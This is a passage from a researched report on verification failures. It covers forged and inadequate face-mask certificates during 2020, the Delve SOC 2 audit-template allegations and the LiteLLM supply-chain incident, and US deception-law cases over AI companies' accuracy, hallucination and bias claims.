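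It's hard to see why an informed buyer would have paid that money. An uninformed buyer might well have thought they were getting a real certificate, and the Federation suspected that many manufacturers did.

Finally, some masks carried CE marks that no certification supported. Safety Gate's *Alert number A12/01197/21* (2021) describes white masks marked FFP2 and CE, some of which let through 26% of particles, more than four times the limit. A buyer can refuse such masks without laboratory tests if the seller cannot produce a declaration of conformity and a type examination certificate. Some of these CE marks also included a certification body's number, used without its permission. ECM, whose number is 1282, told the Federation that the use of its number on masks was fraudulent.

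| Problem | Look up the body in NANDO | Ask the issuer | Match product and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate | Misses it if the forger picked a competent body | Catches it | Catches it only if the forger was careless |
| Genuine paper for another product | Misses it | Catches it if the buyer names the product, not just the number | Catches it |
| Real body outside its remit | Catches it | Can mislead, since the issuer may answer "valid" | Misses it |
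| CE mark with nothing behind it | Catches it if the number belongs to the wrong body | Catches it if the mark carries a body's number | Catches it, since there is no certificate to match |

A careful buyer therefore had to check NANDO and contact the issuer, both of which were free. Many forgers made the buyer's job easier by copying voluntary certificates, which had no legal value even when genuine. They forged those of ECM and of ICR Polska, a Polish company in a similar position. Henk Vanhoutte, the Federation's secretary general, told OCCRP that anyone who falsifies something had "better falsify something that is at least legally valid". ICR Polska's online checker did not distinguish between "invalid" and "fake" certificates, so a buyer couldn't tell whether the company had issued one, but this made no difference because the certificate was worthless either way.

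In September 2022, about two and a half years after the first masks, the European Commission explained to national authorities why voluntary certificates of this kind are not allowed. *Voluntary certification for products subject of EU technical harmonisation legislation* (2022) points out that the CE mark belongs on a product, or in some cases its packaging or accompanying documents, after the prescribed assessment. A body may not use its notified body number for work outside its notification, and the Commission asked the authorities that appoint these bodies to consider withdrawing the notification of any that did. By then the practice had spread to machines for explosive atmospheres and to pyrotechnics.

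### What filtration tests found

A filtration test shows whether a mask works, whether or not its documents are genuine. The Federation warned that a mask with bad papers might still protect its wearer. In Sweden, according to OCCRP, masks with fake or questionable documents failed independent tests more than half the time, a terrible rate for hospital equipment. But a fair number of these masks were good enough, so somebody had paid for a useless certificate when the product might have passed the real examination.

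The largest published set of results comes from the United States. American workplaces normally have to use respirators approved by NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety research, which inspects factories as well as masks. When approved N95 masks ran short, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised certain Chinese masks on 3 April 2020, and its list soon had nearly 90 manufacturers. Most of the masks that NIOSH later tested were claimed to meet the Chinese standard behind the KN95 rating, which is broadly equivalent to FFP2. Manufacturers award themselves this rating and, as HSM's *HSE safety alert against KN95 facemask* explains, no independent body certifies it, so a forger has even less to imitate.

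Andrews, Powers and colleagues, in *Respiratory Protection in a Time of Crisis*, describe how NIOSH then tested masks sent in by hospitals, state governments and employers. The laboratory received at least ten masks of each model and measured how much each one filtered. Between April and 17 August 2020 it ran 356 tests. In 39% of the tests, every mask filtered more than 95% of the particles, as an N95 mask must. In 35%, every mask fell short. In the remaining 26%, some masks passed and others failed, although they had the same label and packaging. In one set of ten, the best mask stopped 92% of the particles and the worst 5%.

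One sample is enough to find a fault in the design, but these masks varied from one to the next. Suppose three in ten masks in a delivery are bad. An inspector who tests one will pass the delivery 70% of the time, while an inspector who tests ten has less than a 3% chance of seeing only good ones. Andrews and colleagues suggest that new factories lacked quality control and that good filter material was scarce. Neither problem requires forgery, since a manufacturer could have had a sample properly certified and then bought worse material the next month.

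The people who sent masks to NIOSH for testing chose them, often without random sampling, so 35% is not the share of bad masks on the American market. NIOSH measured filtration but not fit, and at least 90% of the models had ear loops instead of head straps. No certificates came with the samples, so the laboratory could not tell which claims were forged, though it received several reports of counterfeits.

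NIOSH tested the masks quickly, usually reporting results within 48 hours of receiving them. It finished the first test on 10 April and had tested about 80 sets by the end of the month. On 7 May, 34 days after first authorising the masks, the FDA removed many manufacturers from its list of authorised manufacturers, partly because of the test results. The share of tests in which every mask failed then fell from 40% to 33%. Some of that drop may be due to a change in who requested tests, since federal agencies made 5% of the requests before 7 May and 47% afterwards.

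Over the same period, the main reason for European mask alerts shifted from missing tests to poor filtration. Wierzowiecka and Dąbrowska (2025), in *Evaluation of Protective Mask Notifications to the Safety Gate/RAPEX System*, reviewed every mask alert from 2015 to 2022 and found none before 2020, then 158 in 2020, 139 in 2021 and 55 in 2022. In 2020 the most common reason was that no competent body had properly tested the mask (39% of alerts), followed by poor filtration (37%). By 2022 poor filtration accounted for 85% of alerts, and missing tests for less than a tenth. The most likely explanation is that authorities first caught problems they could see in the paperwork and only later had the laboratory time to measure masks. In 2020, 41% of the alerts that cited the law on protective equipment did not name the standard the mask had failed, which left other countries with less information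 to act on.

### Seizures, prosecutions and masks already gone

OLAF counted 2,416,000 face masks seized under its investigation by the end of 2020. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had quarantined about 1.5 million KN95 masks by the time of its June 2020 alert and kept 25 million items claimed to be FFP3 out of the supply chain. Stopping masks before distribution did the most good, because a mask is thrown away after one or a few shifts, while a recalled charger still has years of use ahead of it. If a hospital gets a 60-day supply of masks and uses them evenly, an alert on day 45 can keep a quarter of them from being worn, but by day 61 none are left.

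In Italy, the financial police in Gorizia seized about 60 million masks across the country because they broke the rules and were dangerous to health. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Mascherine non in regola e pericolose*, these were what remained of about 250 million masks that the national emergency office had inherited from its previous management. Roughly 190 million had therefore already left the stock, nearly 80 times as many as OLAF had seized in 2020. It is uncertain how many of those were bad. Blitz Quotidiano's *Mascherine cinesi, una su due non protegge* reported that about half of the masks tested by laboratories in Turin and Milan did not protect enough, but investigators may have sent in the lots they already suspected. Even if only a quarter of the 190 million were inadequate, that would be more than 47 million masks.

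In Emilia-Romagna, investigators in Ravenna followed a smuggling case to the university hospital trust in Parma, which bought for the whole region at the start of the pandemic. Companies had supplied it with 1.4 million FFP2 masks without proper certification, according to La Cronaca di Ravenna. Blitz Quotidiano's *Mascherine non a norma, 3 milioni vendute agli ospedali* reported that the masks let through more than ten times what the standard allows, which for an FFP2 mask would be over 60% of particles. The police later seized assets worth more than €11 million as the proceeds of smuggling and fraud against hospitals. The seizure penalised the sellers, but only after nurses had worn the masks in 2020.

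Smaller cases began with a suspicious buyer or an early arrest. In April 2020, Dutch authorities arrested a man for allegedly selling 15,000 defective masks with forged ECM papers to healthcare providers. Polizia di Stato's *Cagliari* describes how the owners of a Sardinian pharmacy doubted the documents for 1,800 FFP2 masks and reported them, and the police opened a case against three company directors. The Lithuanian port of Klaipeda bought 30,000 masks with forged ICR Polska certificates from a manufacturer founded on 26 February 2020, and did not distribute them only because another shipment arrived first.

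Authorities did not always order bad masks off the market. Wierzowiecka and Dąbrowska found that in 2020 authorities ordered warning labels in 30% of the mask alerts, withdrawal from sale in 15% and recall from users in 7%. In 2021, withdrawals rose to 43% and recalls to 34%. Officials in 2020 may have thought a weak mask with a warning was better than no mask, which would have been a defensible view in April of that year.

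### Would digital documents have stopped it?

The EU is now making product documents machine-readable. One is the digital product passport, an electronic record mentioned in the draft European Product Act, which people open by scanning a code on the product. From 18 February 2027 it becomes mandatory, first for batteries in electric vehicles, e-bikes and scooters, and for larger industrial batteries. Another is the digital declaration of conformity, which stores the declaration manufacturers already sign as data instead of a scanned page. Mask makers did not have to provide either in 2020, although they could already supply the declaration through a web link.

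Suppose every mask certificate in 2020 had been a digital record with a cryptographic signature. To sign, the issuer computes a fingerprint of the record, like the one for a weights file, and combines it with a secret key that nobody else holds. Anyone can then use the issuer's public key to check that this issuer signed this exact text. Changing one digit of the model number makes the check fail.

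Digitally signed certificates would have dealt with most of the forgeries. A forger without BSI's secret key could not have produced a BSI certificate, and editing a genuine one would have broken the signature. Software could also have checked the issuer against NANDO and rejected ECM for masks, if NANDO listed each body's scope in machine-readable form. For ECM's certificates, this scope check would have been more useful than the signature, because ECM could have signed them itself.

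Copying is harder to stop. Anyone can photograph the code on a genuine box of masks and print it on 10,000 others, and every copy leads to the same genuine record and valid signature. To catch this, the passport would need a separate number for each box, and somebody would have to notice when the same number turned up in both Vilnius and Porto. Even then, a few deliveries might arrive before anyone spotted the duplicate.

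It is also unclear whether anyone would have insisted on the passport. NANDO was public and free in March 2020, and the hospitals that were deceived did not use it. The best argument for the passport is that an automatic check at customs would not depend on a busy purchasing officer. But the Commission loosened the rules that month because proper papers took too long. A government short of masks would probably also have told customs to let through shipments without a valid record, including fraudulent ones.

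Finally, the signature covers the statement, not the mask. If the manufacturer of the masks in the 2021 alert had signed a digital declaration that they met FFP2, the signature would have passed every check, and some of the masks would still have let through 26% of the particles. Investigators would have had a name that the signer could not easily disown, which is useful when the signer is an established company with assets in Europe. If the signer was a factory founded in late February, with a chain of shell companies in between, the name might lead to nobody by the time a laboratory had measured the filter.

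## Compliance reports for AI companies: the Delve allegations

A hospital that doubted its masks in 2020 could send ten of them to a laboratory, but a bank that buys an AI service can't test its supplier's servers and staff that way, so it asks for an auditor's report on them. In *Delve*, an anonymous Substack post published in March, DeepDelver (2026) accused the American start-up Delve, which helps companies obtain such reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. Delve denies this, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stresses that the allegations remain unproven.

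### What the reports cover and who pays for them

The usual report in the United States is SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls. A certified public accountant (CPA) examines the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data and gives an opinion on them, following the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A control might be a rule to disable employees' passwords on the day they leave. According to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy a month before the allegations, a report can address a system's security, availability and processing integrity, and the confidentiality and privacy of its data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months for Delve's clients.

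ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification also requires an independent audit, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

Neither document covers the behaviour of an AI model. A SOC 2 badge on an AI company's home page is a safety claim about how the company looks after data. An auditor may check that the company encrypts its laptops, but not whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or whether the refusal rate on its model card is accurate.

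The dispute over Delve is about who writes which part of a SOC 2 report. The report begins with the auditor's opinion, followed by a signed statement from the audited company's management, the company's description of its own systems, and a list of its controls with the auditor's test and result for each. Software vendors and consultants may help with the description and the list of controls, but the opinion, tests and results must be the auditor's own work.

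The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, mostly because its customers insist on a report. In June 2026, Scytale, another compliance vendor, sent a truck with an LED screen around New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups that their next customer would ask for SOC 2 (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). Scytale makes money from that worry, but Delve's claim of more than 1,700 customers suggests that many companies share it.

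Dozens of vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for these audits. Most are not CPA firms, so they send clients to accountants in their own networks. DeepDelver, who claims to work for a former Delve client, says Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a paid attempt to break into the client's systems). Even if the entire $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. The writer says their company signed anyway and received only an automated scan.

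### What the leaked drafts contain

In late December 2025, someone emailed a few hundred Delve clients warning that a spreadsheet with links to their draft reports was open to the public. Delve confirmed the exposure, blamed human error and assured clients that their reports were still valid. DeepDelver later published the files along with the analysis, so anyone can repeat the counts without having to trust an anonymous author.

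One clumsy sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 drafts in the files, and IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) and others have repeated that number. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because the sentence belongs to the company's description of itself, where a vendor may legitimately offer standard wording. A client who leaves in an untrue sentence has made a false claim, but that doesn't show what the auditor did.

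The auditor's part of the drafts is harder to explain. DeepDelver found identical tests and results in all 259 Type II drafts among the 494. Each stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. Each also reported no security incidents and no significant changes among key staff. For the control on cybersecurity insurance, every draft gave a result about cyber incidents instead of whether the client had insurance. Two of these results had the same word missing.

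If 95% of start-ups get through three months without losing a customer, the chance that 259 of them all do so is 0.95^259, or less than two in a million. There were fewer than 259 real clients, because some of the leaked drafts were trial runs full of random typing such as "sdf", and at least one client had more than one draft. But even with only 100 clients the chance is 0.6%, so somebody almost certainly wrote those results once and copied them.

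Some drafts already contained a favourable opinion, tests and results while the spaces for the client's description, network diagram and signature were still blank. Delve says it provides a draft for customers to edit. The drafts show that the conclusions were in the file before the client had finished describing the system the auditor was supposed to examine, but they can't show what the auditor did next.

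### What DeepDelver infers from them

DeepDelver concludes that the auditors just signed the drafts. The best support is that the final reports for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, differed from their drafts only by a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but two examples are too few to show that. If auditors had changed half of all drafts, two final reports picked at random would both match their drafts a quarter of the time.

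Much of the post concerns a small set of audit firms. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through Accorp, for SOC 2, or Gradient, for ISO 27001. The leaked spreadsheet can't confirm this, because it was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits" and would naturally be full of Accorp's work. DeepDelver also infers from company records and addresses that both firms operate from India and use American mailbox addresses. That matters if Delve told clients that their auditors were American, as DeepDelver alleges, but it isn't evidence that the auditors skipped tests.

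One draft had the cover of a different firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number under the opinion. DeepDelver takes this as a sign that the firms are interchangeable shells. A simpler explanation is that somebody at Delve changed the draft's cover and forgot to change the number. This is more plausible because a final Accorian report for another client had the right number.

The post also contains evidence against its broadest claim. Lovable, an AI coding company, used Delve but had Prescient Assurance as its auditor, and DeepDelver found that Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. Only the description of the company and the list of controls followed Delve's template.

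The writer says their own company accepted minutes of a board meeting that never took place and adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate. If so, the company itself made false claims, on forms that Delve had filled in. The separate accusation that people at Delve intended to deceive relies mostly on inference from who had access to the spreadsheet and what Delve told clients afterwards.

### Delve's answer

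Delve replied on 20 March in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it collects information from clients, gives auditors a dashboard with the evidence and provides a draft report. Licensed auditors, who may be chosen by the client, then test the controls independently and issue the final report, according to Delve. The company argued that overlap between reports is normal because clients adopt a fixed set of controls that follows accepted standards, and the templates come from the auditors. It said the ready-made minutes and policies are starting points that customers must review and change. Delve also described the post as an attack in a competitive industry.

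Much of this is plausible. Two companies with the same control can reasonably have the same test for it, and an accountant who wrote the test wording may let a platform paste it into drafts. The default board minutes that DeepDelver reproduces are mostly an agenda with gaps for the date and the action items, which does look like a template. The form alone doesn't show whether Delve's staff urged clients to accept it unchanged, as DeepDelver says.

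The explanation works less well for the results. Whether a customer left in the past three months depends on the client, so a shared standard can't supply the answer. Delve has since compared itself to tax preparation software and said "we have never signed an audit report", according to the compliance firm Infinity Compliance. The comparison fits Delve's help with a client's description, since tax software fills in the taxpayer's form. But Delve's drafts also included the auditor's findings, which are equivalent to a tax inspector's.

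Delve's defence has changed too. After the December leak, Delve published an article, quoted by DeepDelver, that claimed "no two audit reports are the same". By March, Delve was saying that people should expect reports to overlap.

The auditors' working papers would settle the most serious charge, that auditors signed reports blindly. An auditor should have dated records of the evidence it examined, the samples it drew and who did the work. If Accorp could produce these records for 20 clients, with tests done between the draft and the signature, the charge would fail for those clients. Delve's response included no such records.

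On 3 April Delve said it had evidence that a malicious actor had posed as a customer. That might explain how information got out, but it doesn't affect whether the drafts are accurate. A day later the company confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Its chief executive apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and announced a new network of auditors, with free repeat audits and penetration tests for all customers. This is not an admission of fraud, but it means Delve would pay for, and help choose, the auditors who check whether its earlier clients' reports were sound. A client that wants a convincing second opinion would do better to hire its own auditor.

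### LiteLLM, its malware incident and the lawsuits

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives software developers one interface to more than 100 AI models. On 25 March its website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications that it had obtained through Delve, according to a TechCrunch story carried in StrictlyVC's *ChatGPT Loses Its Apple Exclusive*. An app maker that uses the gateway can pass this claim on by listing LiteLLM as a certified supplier when its own customers ask about security. Similarly, the standard text in the leaked drafts cites the SOC 2 report of whichever cloud provider the client uses.

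On 24 March attackers had published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software. TechInformed describes the attack, based mainly on the company's own account. The attackers first compromised Trivy, another company's security scanner, which LiteLLM ran in its release process without specifying a fixed version. LiteLLM kept the credentials for publishing new releases in the same environment. The malicious versions collected passwords and cloud keys from any computer that installed them. They were available for about 40 minutes, and a researcher at FutureSearch noticed them because a bug in the malware crashed his machine. At 3.4 million downloads a day, there would have been roughly 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would have been of older, clean versions.

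Nothing in that account connects the attack to Delve or to the quality of LiteLLM's audit. People linked the two stories because they happened in the same week and involved the same company. SOC 2 does include a criterion on managing suppliers, but auditors sample how controls worked in the past, so even a thorough auditor could easily have given LiteLLM a clean report a month before somebody broke into Trivy.

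On 30 March LiteLLM announced, without mentioning Delve, that it would seek both certifications again, using Delve's competitor Vanta and independent auditors. In a later, undated notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, LiteLLM announced that an independent auditor had validated the new report and that this completed the recertification. The notice doesn't name the auditor or mention ISO 27001, so a customer who relied on that certificate should ask for the new one.

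Mercor, which hires contractors to train AI models, suffered a data breach through the compromised LiteLLM software, and several people whose data it held sued. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists five suits, including one filed against Mercor alone in California on 1 April. HR Dive reports that the claims include negligence and unjust enrichment. One suit also names Delve and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, according to a Business Insider article reposted by the site corrmag. That plaintiff would presumably have to link a disputed certification to a theft that came through a security scanner, which looks difficult on the facts LiteLLM has given.

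### Who polices the auditors

The EU's market surveillance authorities check products, not private services like a SOC 2 report, which one company buys to reassure another. No US law requires these reports. Only specified readers may see them, so even an inspector with the power to withdraw a bad report would rarely have two to compare.

State boards of accountancy license American accountants and can suspend their licences, according to the directory site SOC 2 Auditors, while membership of the AICPA is voluntary. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) describes a programme in which another accountant examines a sample of a firm's work once every three years. Some states also oversee the reviewers. The New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) shows that the committee meets four times a year, but peer review covers all kinds of accounting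 work, and SOC 2 is a small part of it.

Peer review was badly suited to catching copied reports. A reviewer who opens one SOC 2 file sees a tidy document with sensible tests, but comparing two files would immediately reveal the copying. A firm that signs 500 reports a year would also sign 1,500 in the three years between reviews.

In May, the AICPA warned peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reports that match in these ways do not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to pay for outside reviews of its work or change how it manages quality. From June, AICPA staff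 planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews directly. These measures are sensible, but a firm that passed its review in early 2026 may not face the new questions until 2029 unless somebody complains to a state board.

The guidance names no firm, and no disciplinary case against Delve or its auditors appears to be public. A case may still exist, since state boards often keep complaints confidential at first. The AICPA has also proposed updates to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but better criteria won't help if an auditor doesn't check whether a company meets them.

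The deeper problem is how auditors are paid. Notified bodies also take money from the manufacturers they assess, but EU governments appoint them and can withdraw the appointment. A SOC 2 auditor who gets clients from a platform has to please both the client and the platform. Suppose an auditor charges $3,000 a report, and one platform sends 300 clients a year. A critical report may cost the auditor one client and $3,000, while annoying the platform could cost $900,000 a year. Under the professional standards, the auditor's independence comes into question if the platform promises clients a favourable outcome or the auditor accepts an unrealistic deadline, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

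DeepDelver says Delve boasted that it had never failed an audit. That should worry buyers. Suppose 70% of AI suppliers have sound controls, and an auditor gives clean reports to 95% of those suppliers and 30% of the rest. A clean report then raises the chance that a supplier is sound from 70% to 88%. If the auditor gives every supplier a clean report, the chance stays at 70%, so the report is worthless as evidence.

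### Checks that would have raised the question earlier

The easiest check was to compare suppliers' reports. A large company may hold SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers, and one with two Delve clients among them could have done this without any leak. In the February article in the Journal of Accountancy, a director at the audit firm Schellman was already complaining about vendors whose reports were identical except for the client's logo. Some of the evidence was on public "trust pages" that Delve hosted, where clients listed their security measures. DeepDelver examined 322 of these pages and found that every client with SOC 2 as its only framework had the same number of completed controls, including clients that had not finished their audit.

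Nobody alleges that these reports were forged, which a call to the auditor would have revealed. Accorp would presumably have confirmed its signature, much as ECM could confirm that it had issued its worthless mask papers. A buyer would learn more by asking who did the tests, on which dates, and how many employees or systems the auditor sampled. A buyer can also look up the firm's latest peer review where it is public, and SOC 2 Auditors advises checking whether the reviewer looked at any SOC work.

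Reading the report would have helped in some cases. Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, wrote its own detailed description and claimed that the audit covered five areas, from security to privacy, but DeepDelver found controls and tests only for security. A reader with just the draft and no special knowledge could have noticed the mismatch.

Finally, a buyer can ask for the evidence behind one or two claims. This apparently happened to the writer's company. Many of its customers never opened the SOC 2 report, but a few asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company could not answer honestly and lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. Those customers caught the problem by email months before the leak, but each caught it at only one supplier and had no system like Safety Gate for warning other buyers.

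## False accuracy and safety statements by AI developers: US cases

A bank that doubts a supplier's audit report can ask for more evidence or walk away, but the supplier can still show the report to others. An authority with power over advertising can stop the claim itself. US authorities usually do this under deception law, which bans misleading statements in trade. Between September 2024 and August 2025, they settled three cases about AI products under this law: software that summarises hospital records, a face recognition system, and a detector for AI-written text.

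### What deception law covers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. A company does not need prior approval, a signed declaration of conformity or a technical file to advertise a product as 98% accurate. The authorities usually step in only after a customer, a competitor or a journalist complains.

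The FTC's staff then investigate and draft the charges, which the agency also calls a complaint. The commissioners can issue it when they have "reason to believe" that a company broke the law and they think a case is in the public interest, as the FTC explained when it announced the face recognition case. The company can fight the charges or accept a consent order. After 30 days of public comment, the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. A final order has the force of law for the company's future conduct, and in December 2024 each violation could cost up to $51,744. The original misleading claim may bring no fine, and neither of the two FTC settlements described here included one.

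A seller must have evidence for a claim when making it. The FTC can therefore win by showing either that the claim is untrue or that the seller had no adequate tests. An unsupported claim can break the law even if it later turns out to be right.

Market surveillance authorities examine the product itself, so a dangerous charger is illegal even if its label is honest. FTC lawyers look at what an advertisement claims and what the seller knew when writing it, so the seller of a poor AI detector can usually keep selling it after admitting that it is poor. The FTC can go further when a company's conduct is the problem. It banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, over allegations that the chain had failed to prevent harm to its customers.

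### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads hospital patients' records and drafts summaries for doctors and nurses. Like other language models, it can hallucinate, stating things that appear nowhere in the records. According to the Texas Attorney General's (2024) press release about its settlement with the company, at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, which was advertised as having a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Investigators concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

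The company had earlier published a much looser figure. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 patients, and gave the rate as "<.001" at the top of the press release and as less than 0.1% further down. Both mean fewer than 1 in 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported the later claim as less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The digits match, so somebody may have added a percent sign to a fraction, which would make the rate look a hundred times lower. The software may also have improved, since the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling fast. Neither the company's announcement nor the state's includes test data that would show which explanation is right.

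Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. If just under 1 in 1,000 contained a severe error, up to 5,400 summaries would be affected, compared with about 54 at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

To support the tighter claim, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. It could then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, because by the detection formula given earlier, a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing no severe errors if the true rate were 1 in 100,000. If the company found one severe error, it would need a sample of about 474,000.

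Checking AI output also takes time. In a study reported by Clinical Trials Arena, a clinician took 92 minutes on average to check one AI-written medical summary. Marking every error for research is slow, so the table also gives the hours for a five-minute check.

| Claimed rate of severe errors | Error-free summaries needed | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 92 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 4,600 |
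| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | 460,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 | 4.6 million |

At 1,800 working hours a year, the quick check in the middle row would take one clinician about 14 years, and the thorough one more than 250. The chief executive also said in 2023 that the company was on track for less than one error in a million summaries. The company had written only about a million by then, so it could not have supported that rate even by checking every one perfectly.

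Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The company denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The state never published an error rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's claim was wrong, or by how much.

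The assurance runs for five years, to 2029, although the attorney general could rescind it after one year at the company's request. There is no public sign that this has happened. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its note-taking software in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. A hospital that buys the new product should ask whether any accuracy figure it sees comes from the old one.

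### IntelliVision and "zero" bias

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software to manufacturers to build into their own products. Its parent company used it in a home security system and a smart home touch panel that let residents in by scanning their faces. The people who depended on IntelliVision's claims had therefore probably never visited its website. From late 2018 to early 2024, the company claimed there that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. It also said that a photograph could not fool the software, and told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

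The best evidence on two of these claims was already public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face recognition algorithms from many companies and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the algorithms ranked outside the top 100 for false non-matches, in which an algorithm fails to recognise the right person.

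The training claim also proved false. The company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of their faces with software. Ten variants of each face would give a million images of only 100,000 people. Altered copies of one person's face give a system little information about how people differ.

The FTC called the company's statements about accuracy and training data false or misleading. It charged that the statements about bias and photographs were false or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to prove them untrue. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) also contrasts the accuracy claim with the company's place in the NIST results.

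No test can show that bias is exactly zero. Suppose the software wrongly accepts a stranger once in 10,000 attempts for one group of people and three times in 10,000 for another. If the company tries 1,000 pairs of strangers from each group, it has a 67% chance of seeing no errors in either group. It could then truthfully report that it had found no difference, although one group faces three times the risk. A useful claim would give each group's error rate and the number of comparisons tested.

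The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision after a 5-0 vote and no public comments. The company may not misrepresent the software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its resistance to spoofing, and it must have competent and reliable testing before making any claim about them. The order dates from January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, still listed the final order with no changes in January 2026.

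### Workado and a test on the wrong kind of text

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Its main customers included marketers and students, and an unlimited subscription cost $49 a month. Until about June 2024, Workado advertised 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also advertised that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

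The FTC's *Complaint* traces Workado's detector to an open-weight model that two students in Norway made for an undergraduate thesis and uploaded to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The students trained it on abstracts of research papers, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic and non-academic text and published both sets of results. Workado advertised the academic result without testing the model on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

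Sivesind and Winje (2023), in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, report 98.2% accuracy on academic text for this kind of detector, very close to the advertised figure. On non-academic text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The students had also published detectors trained on a mixture of sources, one of which scored 0.997 out of 1 on their Wikipedia data, on a measure that combines missed AI texts with false alarms. Workado could have used one of these as a better starting point for free, although it would still have needed to test it on marketing copy and on text from Claude and Bard.

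In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC misread the 53% figure as the detector's accuracy on general text. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, whereas accuracy counts correct verdicts on all texts, including human ones. If the results for AI and human texts come from one test with equal numbers of each, then out of 1,000 texts the detector caught 266 of the 500 by AI and cleared 479 of the 500 by people. It would rarely have flagged human writing as AI, but about a third of the texts it passed as human would have come from an AI. That is bad for a product advertised as 98% accurate, but much better than a coin toss, which would wrongly flag half of the human texts.

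Workado neither admitted nor denied the charges. The FTC approved the final order 3-0, and the complaint is dated 21 August 2025. The IntelliVision case began under a Democratic chair and the Workado case ended under a Republican, so the principle that an AI company needs evidence for its figures seems to have survived the change of administration.

Under the order, Workado must have adequate evidence whenever it makes or repeats a claim. This requirement suits AI products because a figure from an old test becomes outdated when the model or its users change. Workado must also email its subscribers to say that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim, and send the agency sworn reports. FTC staff may pose as customers to check the company's compliance, much as EU inspectors may buy goods under a cover identity. The email doesn't go to people who only used the free version or to students whose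 teachers ran their essays through the tool.

A promising requirement seems to be missing from the FTC's final order on Workado. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says that Workado would have to describe the evidence for any new claim on its own web pages within a day of making the claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) still refers to such a provision by name in a definition but doesn't contain it, and the FTC's summary of the final terms leaves it out. Workado therefore has to keep its evidence for the FTC but doesn't have to show it to customers.

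The FTC's order against Workado should last until 2045. As of January 2026, the case page, *WORKADO, LLC, a limited liability company, f/k/a CONTENT AT SCALE AI*, showed that the FTC had approved the order and listed no later change.

### What a buyer could have asked for

The records that the Workado order requires the company to keep are a good checklist for anyone buying an AI product. They include the test protocol, the data and its sources, the steps taken to keep test data separate from training data, the full statistical results, and the company's reasons for thinking that the test data suits the way customers will use the product. Having to record those reasons would have exposed the problem, since the company could not have explained why research abstracts were a good test for marketing copy.

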